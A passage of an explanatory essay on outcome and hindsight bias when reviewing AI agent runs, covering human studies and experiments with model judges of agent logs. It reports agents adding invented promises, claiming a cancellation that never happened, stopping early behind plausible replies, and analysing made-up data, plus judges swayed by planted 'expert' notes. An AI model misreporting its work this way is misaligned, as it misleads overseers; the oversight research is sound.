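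Journals have retracted several other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the four researchers, over problems with the data. This paper has an entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work. The other three researchers state there that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data for the five experiments, and that nobody else, including Gino, had access to the files. If so, the concerns about Gino's data don't extend to this paper, but this is the co-authors' own account and not an independent check.

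Kneer and his colleagues, a separate group, paired identical conduct with different results, so their experiments neither repeat nor contradict the work of Sezer and colleagues. In Sezer and colleagues' pairs, the worse conduct had the better result. Results are often easier to compare than intentions, so seeing such cases side by side may make the results stand out.

Both kinds of comparison can arise in agent review. To check for outcome bias, a company could show a reviewer the log of the database job twice, once ending cleanly and once ending in data loss, and ask for a rating of the decision each time. The steps are identical, so any difference between the ratings must come from the result. The risk of outcome bias is greater when a company is choosing between two agents. Suppose one skipped the backup and finished cleanly, while the other made a backup and did a trial run but still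 lost data, which had a 1% chance of happening. A results table with the two agents in adjacent rows would resemble the comparison that increased the bias.

Sezer and colleagues also found that drawing attention to people's intentions before revealing the results made participants who judged both people together less biased. Likewise, before revealing the results, the company could show the reviewer what each agent did and ask them to compare the agents' precautions.

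### Following what the agent saw

Wu and colleagues tested whether seeing a situation as the original decision makers saw it reduces hindsight bias. They used photographs that started very blurred and gradually became clearer, but never became sharp. One group of students, the performers, decided whether each photograph contained a person. Other students, the evaluators, estimated how many performers had thought it did.

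Some evaluators learned the answer by seeing the sharp photograph first. Their estimates were about 35 percentage points higher for photographs with a person than for those without, even after the researchers adjusted for how many performers had really reported a person. The difference was about 18 points among evaluators who read the answer in a sentence, and 8 among those who had no answer. If this carries over to agent review, opening the clean database before reading the log could bias a reviewer more than reading the word "successful".

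In a second experiment, the researchers tracked where people looked. For photographs that contained a person, bias was greatest when evaluators and performers differed most in where they looked. People who already know the person's location look there and spend less time on the shadow or tree that misled the others.

The third experiment tested a remedy based on this finding. In the first half, 34 evaluators worked as before. In the second half, they also saw dots moving across each photograph to show where performers had looked. For photographs with a person, average hindsight bias fell from 6.7 points to 3.2. It also fell from 7.9 points to 6.3 among 37 evaluators who never saw the dots, and the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance (p = 0.20). There is stronger evidence that the dots improved the accuracy of estimates, which rose significantly more in the group that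 saw them. For photographs without a person, the dots had no clear effect on either measure.

Wu argued in an article from Caltech that judging an event fairly afterwards requires a record of "not just what is seen, but how people look at it". A log normally shows which files an agent opened, but a reviewer can easily treat every fact in the company's systems as something the agent knew. Software could replay the log in order, hiding later steps and marking what the agent had read before each action. If the agent lost data by merging two customers called Maria Lopez, the replay would show whether their different addresses had appeared on its screen before the merge. It wouldn't show whether the addresses influenced the agent, and the agent's written reasoning may not either.

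A long replay could also increase hindsight bias. Gordon cites a 1981 experiment in which a long description of an event produced more of this bias than a short one, perhaps because it gave people more details that seemed to lead to the result. The replay should therefore pause just before risky steps, such as the deletion, and ask what could happen next. An engineer who wrote down worries before the run should reread them then. Wu and colleagues mention a small study in which people showed less hindsight bias after seeing a record of their own earlier thoughts.

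A reviewer who knows the outcome can also compare their judgment with that of people who don't. Gordon describes a training exercise recounted by former members of Israeli military intelligence. Trainees receive disguised versions of the intelligence available before the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 and estimate how likely an attack is. Many Israelis regard the failure to foresee that attack as inexcusable, yet year after year the trainees fail to predict it. The account is second-hand, but a company could easily copy the exercise by removing the names from the database log, cutting it off before the deletion, and asking a few engineers from another team how risky the job looks.

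### Showing 4 losses in 100

Reviewers can also be told what the risk actually was, which none of these remedies does. In Kneer and Skoczeń's final test, people read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. Whether the flood happened then made almost no difference to how likely it seemed (d = 0.10), and no significant difference to how negligent they thought the farmer was. But they still blamed and punished her more after a flood, in line with Baron and Hershey's findings. More than half also put the chance of a flood above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that the remedy might work better if the expert's figure were more prominent.

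Showing how similar cases turned out can make other possible results prominent. Gordon suggests adapting a procedure that Kahneman and Tversky devised for predictions. The judge first chooses a class of similar cases and finds out how often each result occurred. The judge then makes an estimate from an impression of the case at hand and moves it towards the average for the class. The worse such impressions have predicted past results, the closer the estimate should be to the average. Gordon presents this as an idea for further research on hindsight bias and points out that it needs events that recur. There is no useful class of wars like the one in Nepal, but a company can repeat a database job as often as it likes on a test copy.

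The reviewer could then see a grid of 100 results with about 4 squares marked "data lost". This would show both the odds and the other possible outcome, combining two of the remedies Kneer and Skoczeń tested separately. A second grid, for jobs with a backup and a trial run, would have about one such square.

The number of losses will vary by chance. If the true risk is 4%, 100 test runs will show between 1 and 8 losses about 96% of the time. With 100 runs of each method, there is about a 12% chance that the jobs without a backup will lose data no more often than the jobs with one, which would make the precautions look pointless. With 400 runs of each, that chance is below 1%.

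The company also has to decide whether to repeat the original request or the commands in the log. If it gives the agent the request again, the agent may sometimes make a backup, so the grid will show how risky the agent's habits are. To show how risky this deletion was, the company should repeat the commands while varying the conditions, for example by breaking the connection at random moments or loading different customer records. Repeating them on the same copy under the same conditions would probably produce 100 clean results.

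## Instructions, fixed criteria and what reviewers answer for

Repeating a deletion 400 times on a test copy takes work, so many companies would probably first try telling reviewers to ignore the result, which takes almost none.

### Telling people to ignore the result

Instructions have done little to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski list experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which it did not help to tell people about the bias, urge them to try harder, or reward them for unbiased answers.

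Outcome bias may respond better to instructions. Evaluators who know that an auditor missed a fraud tend to rate the same work lower. In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) tested instructions for people judging an auditor's work in a negligence case. A plain warning that the outcome might bias them had only a weak effect. Two stronger instructions reduced the bias significantly, one stressing that letting the outcome affect the rating is faulty reasoning and the other stressing how serious the evaluation was.

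Plain warnings are probably weak for two reasons. People can't tell how much a result has changed their rating, so they don't know how much to correct it. Many also believe that the result should count, as most people who rated the heart operation online did. They can read "the result may influence you" and see nothing to correct, whereas an explanation of why the result is irrelevant challenges their belief. Stressing the seriousness of the task probably makes people take more care. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that the bias has both reasoning and motivational parts.

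Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposed that jurors feel bad when they learn of a loss and treat the feeling as evidence against the auditor. A reviewer who is relieved to see a clean database could similarly treat the relief as evidence that the agent worked well, and a warning about outcome bias wouldn't remove the relief.

It makes some sense that instructions would work better against outcome bias than against hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts that a result is irrelevant can leave it out of the rating, but can't choose to see the odds as they looked beforehand. However, this comparison draws on different experiments, and Clarkson and colleagues studied only bad outcomes.

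For the database job, a plain warning would be "Do not let the result influence your rating." A stronger one might read: "Jobs without a backup finish cleanly 96 times in 100, so a clean finish does not show that skipping the backup was acceptable. Other teams will use your rating to decide whether this agent may delete customer records." Neither would help a reviewer who hadn't noticed the missing backup.

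### Standards set in advance

In company law, judges can examine how directors made a decision instead of its result. Under the business judgment rule, a court won't second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors made it in good faith and with due care and most of them had no conflicting interest. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the state's courts usually assess care by looking at which material the directors saw, whether they had enough time to study it and questioned it properly, and whether they took expert advice. Directors don't have to read everything, but they shouldn't blindly accept what managers tell them.

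The courts intervene only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do. The state reasons that shareholders wouldn't want directors to avoid worthwhile risks for fear of a lawsuit. Schwarcz (2024), in *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking*, adds that some failures have a small chance of happening however well managers decide, so a failure shouldn't automatically count as their fault. An engineer whose agent made a backup, did a trial run and still lost data deserves the same protection.

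Directors lose this protection if they don't follow a sound procedure. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a trial judge found that a board had informed itself properly before approving a merger. The appeal court called this finding clearly erroneous and ruled against the directors. In a later opinion about the Walt Disney Company, published on the Delaware Courts website, the court was reluctant to second-guess an independent board. But the shareholders alleged that the directors had exercised no judgment at all, and the court thought this raised a real question about their liability. Similarly, a reviewer who approves an agent's run without opening the log has made no judgment for others to defer to.

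The two courts in *Van Gorkom* could disagree partly because "informed" is a matter of degree. A company can set more specific criteria for its agents. For the database job, they might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| The agent made a backup | A backup file dated before the deletion, and a successful test of restoring from it |
| The agent checked its authority | A request or permission that covers this table and this kind of change |
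| A person approved the irreversible step | Approval of the deletion command itself, not just of the general plan |
| The agent read what it needed to know | Log entries showing that it compared addresses or account numbers as well as names |

The company should write the list before the run, because knowing the result could affect which items seem important. A missing item would then count against the run whether or not any data was lost. If every item is present and the job still loses data, the loss alone wouldn't count against the agent, though the company might look for a fault that the list doesn't cover.

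The business judgment rule mostly helps people who were careful and unlucky, because shareholders have little reason to sue over a decision that made money. Reviewers of agents more often face work that was careless and lucky, so the company would have to apply the list to successful runs as strictly as to failed ones.

Some evidence suggests that more complete measures reduce outcome bias. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches sharply lowered their ratings after narrow losses, and three times as many players left the team. The bias was greater when coaches based their ratings on less complete objective measures. Ferguson didn't test checklists, though, and a checklist covers only what its writers thought of. If nobody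 had foreseen that two customers might share a name, the last row of the table wouldn't mention addresses.

### When careful checking finds nothing

Reviewers may also approve work too easily because objecting is bad for their careers. Auditors face this problem when they see something odd in a client's accounts. NC State (2021), the university of one of the main researchers on the subject, points out that following up an oddity can exceed the budget, delay other work and strain relations with the client, and that most oddities have innocent explanations.

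Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how superiors evaluate a staff member whose extra checking was justified. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in each version, and only the result differed. Superiors gave significantly lower evaluations when the checking found no error in the accounts. Schaefer and Brazel explain in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that superiors did this even when they had approved the extra work in advance.

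Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the same penalty in a replication. It also persisted when the staff member recorded why they went over budget. Junior auditors know about the penalty, which gives them a reason to investigate less thoroughly.

The same rule would punish someone who halts an agent run that would have gone well. Suppose an engineer sees that the agent is about to delete records without a backup, stops it, and has it make a backup and do a trial run first. Over 100 such halts, these precautions would prevent about three data losses. If each loss costs $100,000 and each halt costs $200 in staff time, the halts would prevent about $300,000 in losses at a cost of $20,000.

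But nobody can tell which three halts prevented a loss. A halt looks unnecessary if the job then finishes cleanly, and useless if the job loses data anyway. A manager who judges halts by their results will therefore never see one that looks worthwhile, unless the trial run exposes an error. The engineer is worse off than the auditor, whose extra checking does sometimes find something. A colleague who lets such jobs run will finish sooner and get a clean result 96 times in 100.

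One remedy is to have the manager consider the engineer's position. In *A Matter of Perspective* (2023), Brown and Millar asked some supervising auditors to take the staff member's perspective before evaluating that person's justified checking. When the checking found nothing, these supervisors gave higher ratings than the others did. They were also about equally likely to rate the performance "above expectations" whatever the result. This approach helps when good work is rated unfairly low. It is less obviously useful for judging an agent that skipped a backup and got lucky, because that rating is already too high.

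Rewarding people for justified checks can backfire. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer asked 112 auditors to imagine that they had recently done justified checking that found nothing. Half received a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. They then reviewed the same client's sales, which had grown while other figures, such as the number of customers, had fallen.

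The auditors tended to see the good evaluation as unexpected luck, unlikely to happen again, which made them less inclined to investigate the sales figures further. They recognised that a larger fall in customers was more suspicious, but were no more likely to act on it. They were also less willing to tell their manager about the most serious warning signs. By contrast, auditors who said that supervisors had regularly rewarded them for justified checking were more motivated to check. This finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company should credit every justified halt instead of giving an occasional prize.

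Some supervisors already reward checking that finds nothing. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey of 127 audit supervisors, in which three of 19 characteristics were strongly associated with rewarding such checking. The supervisors who rewarded it were better at suspending judgment, had been rewarded for their own scepticism, and had worked in places where junior and senior staff consulted each other. With 19 characteristics, one might stand out by chance. Two of the three concern workplace culture, which a company can change.

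### Answering for the process or for the result

A company also has to decide whether its reviewers must justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Process accountability worked better in most earlier experiments. People who had to answer for results were more likely to stick with failing investments and thought in less complex ways. But these experiments usually lasted a single session, and in them good practice led fairly reliably to good results.

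An experiment in a forecasting tournament led to a different conclusion. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of political events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same 90-minute forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their accuracy, or both equally.

Half of the process score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated each person's written reasons without seeing the probability. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs, the score is

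(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

Someone who always gave the right answer to a two-option question a 63% chance would score about 0.28, and someone who always gave it 59% would score about 0.33. The difference was modest, but it grew over time. It was smaller among individual forecasters, and it wasn't significant on average on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals who answered for both did about as well as those who answered for accuracy alone.

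Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% of those from the accuracy group. These changes improved the forecasts 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from.

The researchers believe that forecasters learned things from the results that the guidelines didn't cover. The tournament suited this kind of learning because people could answer up to 137 questions, each with a clear result. They also gave probabilities, so a forecaster who had put an event at 60% lost relatively little when it didn't happen. The process group may have been at a disadvantage because it received its scores only once a month, while the accuracy group got feedback about three times a month. Different guidelines might also have worked better.

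Reviewers of database jobs would learn much more slowly from results. Suppose one reviewer correctly puts the risk of skipping the backup at 4% and another puts it at 1%. After 100 such jobs, the second reviewer still has a 23% chance of having the better Brier score, which happens if the jobs produce two or fewer losses.

A company can avoid this problem by holding reviewers accountable for the results of their reviews instead of the results of the agents' jobs. It could add logs with known faults to the queue and count how many each reviewer finds. If a log showed a missing backup, the reviewer would be scored on finding it, whether or not the job had gone well. Reviewers could also explain their verdicts, which would make them accountable for both process and results. The tournament suggests that this combination needn't make them less accurate.

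Process accountability can lead to too much paperwork. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey in which auditors said that inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical, while excessive documentation made them less so. A reviewer who has to write a page about every run may spend more time writing it than reading the log.

### The effort of rejecting

Even a little extra work can affect whether people object to an AI's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the correct one.

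Having to type a correction made participants less likely to reject figures, whether the figures were wrong or correct. Participants who had to type one were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

A reviewer who needlessly objects to the database job wastes a few minutes, but accepting a missing backup can lead to losing customer records. If a reviewer can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject, the form encourages the more harmful mistake. The company could ask for a short reason for either decision. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's work and another correct it.

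A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference to accuracy, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. Seeing three correct figures first, rather than three wrong ones, didn't clearly make participants less careful either, but they would have had to work out for themselves that those figures were correct.

Attitudes mattered more. Among the participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI accepted more errors. The type of error also mattered, as people caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the task's rules for what counted as an emission figure. Someone who doesn't know that a job needs a backup will have similar trouble noticing that one is missing, and a written list of requirements should help with this.

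### Training reviewers or redesigning the decision

Warnings and training are meant to change how people think, while a shorter rejection form changes the decision they face. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing many kinds of bias. Of these, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, 62 tested changes to the decision or to how people saw the information, and 6 combined the two. Both approaches reduced biases of every type the review covered.

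None of the experiments directly compared redesign with training, warnings and feedback, so the review can't show which works better. More than a third of the redesign experiments took place in real settings, compared with 16% of the others, and the redesign experiments had about ten times as many participants on average. The review covered only experiments published in relatively influential journals, which may have been more likely to publish experiments in which the remedy worked.

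Fasolo and colleagues describe an interactive computer game that combined training with feedback and reduced several biases for up to three months. For agent review, the equivalent might be practice on logs with known faults, followed by an explanation of what the reviewer missed. But every reviewer would have to take the training and then apply it under time pressure.

Redesign leaves less for reviewers to do, but someone has to know the better choice in advance. The company knows that a deletion from a live database needs a backup, so its software can block the command until a test of restoring the data has succeeded. Reviewers then don't have to notice a missing backup or resist excusing it. The company can't do this for faults it hasn't foreseen, such as an unusual way of confusing two customers, so it would still need reviewers with the skill and time to look for them.

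## Having a model check the steps

Researchers call a model that grades other models' work a judge. A judge can read every line of every log, so a company could use one to look for faults that its reviewers lack the time and skill to find. Cao and colleagues already relied on GPT-5 to find faults in successful runs. But a judge might excuse a missing backup because the job went well, as people do.

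### A support desk with planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 runs at a simulated customer-support desk. The desk's written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm that the customer is eligible before refunding anything. A fixed script produced 100 clean runs. Software made each of the other 300 by changing one step in a clean run and replaying it, so Mohammadi knew what was wrong with each faulty run and which clean run it came from.

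Like a real payment system, the desk's system pays out a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility. If the customer was owed the full price anyway, the payment and the final reply are the same as in the clean run. Such a run is a corrupt success, like the database job without a backup.

The main judge was an older model, small enough to run on one workstation. One version, the reply judge, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other, the step judge, read the whole log and had instructions to check each step. Both had the written procedure.

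Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. The reply judge can't have detected these faults, because the text it read was identical to the text from the clean run. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of them, because it tended to flag refunds. It also flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund.

Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination:

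paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge that flags every fault and no clean run scores 1, and one that flags both equally often scores 0.

| Type of run | Reply judge: flagged | Reply judge: paired score | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right outcome | 43% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Reply unchanged, wrong outcome | 73% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
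| Invented promise added to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Agent stopped early | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Clean | 33% | – | 0% | – |

Results from an even smaller model show why the subtraction is necessary. When told to check each step, the model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also all 100 clean ones.

A company could test a judge on its own logs in the same way. It might take 50 careful database jobs that included a backup, rerun them on a test copy of the database without making the backup, and give the judge all 100 logs. If the judge flags 45 of the 50 jobs without a backup and 10 of the 50 with one, it scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

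### Missing information or bias

The reply judge scored zero because it lacked information that was in the log, so its score isn't evidence of outcome bias. The remedy is to give it the log. It would show outcome bias if it had the log, which records that the agent skipped the eligibility check, and still passed the agent because the refund was correct.

In a second experiment, Mohammadi varied what the judge saw and what it had to do separately. These are the paired scores for the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged:

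| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw only the request and reply** | 0 | About 0 |
| **Saw every step** | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The 0.69 comes from a judge that could see every step but had instructions to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent issued without the check or for the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. A company that gives a model the full log and asks "Did the job go well?" may therefore miss faults that the same model would report if asked about the steps.

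These misses aren't clear evidence of outcome bias either, since the judge had been told to concentrate on the reply. The closest thing to a test of bias is the skipped eligibility check. The step judge flagged it in all 25 runs where the refund was correct anyway, and in all 25 where it was not. The judge showed no sign of leniency towards harmless violations, but because it caught every violation, a bias could have gone undetected. It also had a written rule to apply, which a judge of the database job might not have.

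### Where the step judge failed

The step judge rarely checked whether the final reply was true. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added one of four invented promises to its reply. The judge caught one of these, an apology offering a voucher, in all 8 runs that included it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the log. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. A company would need to check the agent's final reply separately.

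The planted faults were also easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi ran the same small model as the agent 60 times, and simple automated checks found 13 runs in which the agent had stopped too early. The step judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted. In the runs the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that read like a solution.

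A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of a company's runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags could be mistaken.

For some faults, a company doesn't need a language model. A program with eight fixed rules caught every refund made without an eligibility check, at no cost and with no false alarms on the clean runs. Rules work less well when a job can be done in several acceptable ways. A rule requiring the steps in a fixed order caught every run in which the agent had skipped the policy, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that had passed the other checks. A model is more useful for faults that nobody has written a rule for, but this experiment tested those faults least.

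### Broken reasoning behind a right answer

Another test, fallacy oversight, comes closer to outcome bias by measuring how often a judge ignores bad reasoning when the final answer is correct. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran it on current models in October 2026, using 500 maths and science questions from an existing benchmark.

Each question comes with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. The benchmark's creators had a language model rewrite the clearer answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed the same. A judge that preferred the clearer answer before should now prefer the other one. Judges sometimes also change their minds when they get the same question twice, so Lukassen and colleagues corrected for this:

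overlooked flaws = share of verdicts that stay the same after the rewrite + share that stay the same on a plain repeat − 1

For GPT-6.1 Sol, 8% of verdicts stayed the same after the rewrite and 98.9% stayed the same on a repeat, which gives about 7 overlooked flaws per 100.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 0 to 2 |
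| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 7 to 13 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole interval is above 5. Of the five models from 2026, only Gemini 3.8 Flash is biased by that definition. Newer models aren't consistently better, since GPT-4o overlooked the fewest flaws.

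The rewritten reasoning was often absurd. One answer calculates a magazine's price by dividing by "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale". Overlooking even a few such answers is slightly worrying, and a judge that catches them may still miss a less obvious error, such as a missing backup. The judges could also compare the broken answer with a sound one, whereas a reviewer usually has only one log.

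The same researchers found that tone had a much larger effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Still, the way an agent writes its report may affect how a judge rates it.

### Hearing a verdict first

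A judge with tools can query the database itself instead of relying on the log. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this keeps the judge from being swayed when it is told what to conclude. Four judges assessed whether agents had completed their tasks, with and without a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict. When that verdict had been correct, the note led the judge to reverse it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and the type of task.

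In one case an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. With no note about the outcome, the judge counted the records, checked several of them and passed the run. When given a note that the agent had failed, the judge made the same checks and found the same 200 records, but failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. It accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. Both models also reversed themselves more often in the cases they investigated longest, so telling them to investigate longer may not help.

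A note saying the work was complete is closer to what a reviewer hears after a successful run. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming success did less damage than notes claiming failure, but they could still make a judge check less. One agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead analysed 12 employees it had made up. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After reading that the work was "definitely complete", the judge made 11 calls and rated it 95% complete. It noticed that the data looked like a sample but called this a minor concern.

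These judges were assessing the result, so their mistakes resemble false successes more than corrupt successes. Giving some weight to an expert is also reasonable. When the judge's original verdict was wrong, the note led the judge to correct it 30% of the time, and about a third of those corrections came from better investigation. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

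A company that wants to assess only the steps can avoid most of this trade-off by not showing the judge the agent's report or any earlier verdicts. It should also remove the agent's praise of its own work from the log. A note in the middle of the log had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions, so a line such as "all checks pass" might still influence the judge.

### Hindsight and luck

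Current models seem fairly good at ignoring a known outcome when told to. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 short descriptions of situations and asked how likely various outcomes were. In separate sessions, Jhang told the models that an outcome had happened and asked them to estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than when they had not been told the outcome, the opposite of hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students, given a similar task, shifted their estimates 9.2 points towards the outcome they knew.

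The instruction affected some models' estimates. Sonnet's were 3.93 points higher without it. Jhang took the descriptions from a public collection, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Other research is less encouraging. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which knowing the outcome affected language models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than people's. The study's models are now old.

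Nakayashiki tested whether luck changes what models do next. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools. One had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time in a log, and the other 50% to 70%. A model read about an earlier run, whose result the researcher had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the earlier result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

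After the better tool had failed by chance, models with this lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models with an irrelevant note instead. After the worse tool had succeeded by luck, they chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the note. The effect of a chance failure varied greatly among the 11 models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time. Some switching may have been reasonable, because half of the logs didn't rule out a continuing fault as the cause of the failure. The effect was much smaller when the log did rule this out.

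The result for lucky successes is encouraging, but choosing the next tool is different from judging the last decision. A model could recommend a backup for the next database job and still call the last one acceptable because no data was lost. The log also included each tool's record, which made the better choice obvious.

A direct test would be inexpensive. A company could give a judge model the log of the database job in hundreds of fresh sessions, vary only the stated result, and compare how often the model flags the missing backup.

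### What the reviewer should receive

For now, the safest arrangement is probably to have the model list its findings on the steps, and to show them to the reviewer before the result. For the database job, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Finding | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Backup before deletion | No backup found | Deletion command, step 31 |
| Match on more than a name | Agent compared names only | Search command, step 12 |
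| Permission for this table | Permission found | Original request |

The list should not end in "pass" or "fail", because an overall verdict might sway the reviewer as the expert's note swayed the judges. Each finding should point to a line that the reviewer can read. When Mohammadi's step judge caught a fault in a step that the agent had carried out, it always identified the right step, but it misclassified 29% of the faults it caught. A missing backup has no line of its own, so the finding should point to the deletion that the agent should have delayed.

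The reviewer would rate the decision based on these findings and the log, and only then see the report and an independent check of the database.

The experiments in this section all measured what models concluded, not what a person did with the conclusions, so none of them tested this arrangement. The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested a requirements list that participants saw together with the agent's answer. Some of the ticks on that list repeated the agent's mistakes, and a model that relies on the same log could repeat them too.

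To test the arrangement, a company could give three groups of reviewers successful runs with known faults. The first group would see the model's findings before the result, the second would see both together, and the third would get no findings. Comparing the third group with the other two would show whether the model helps.
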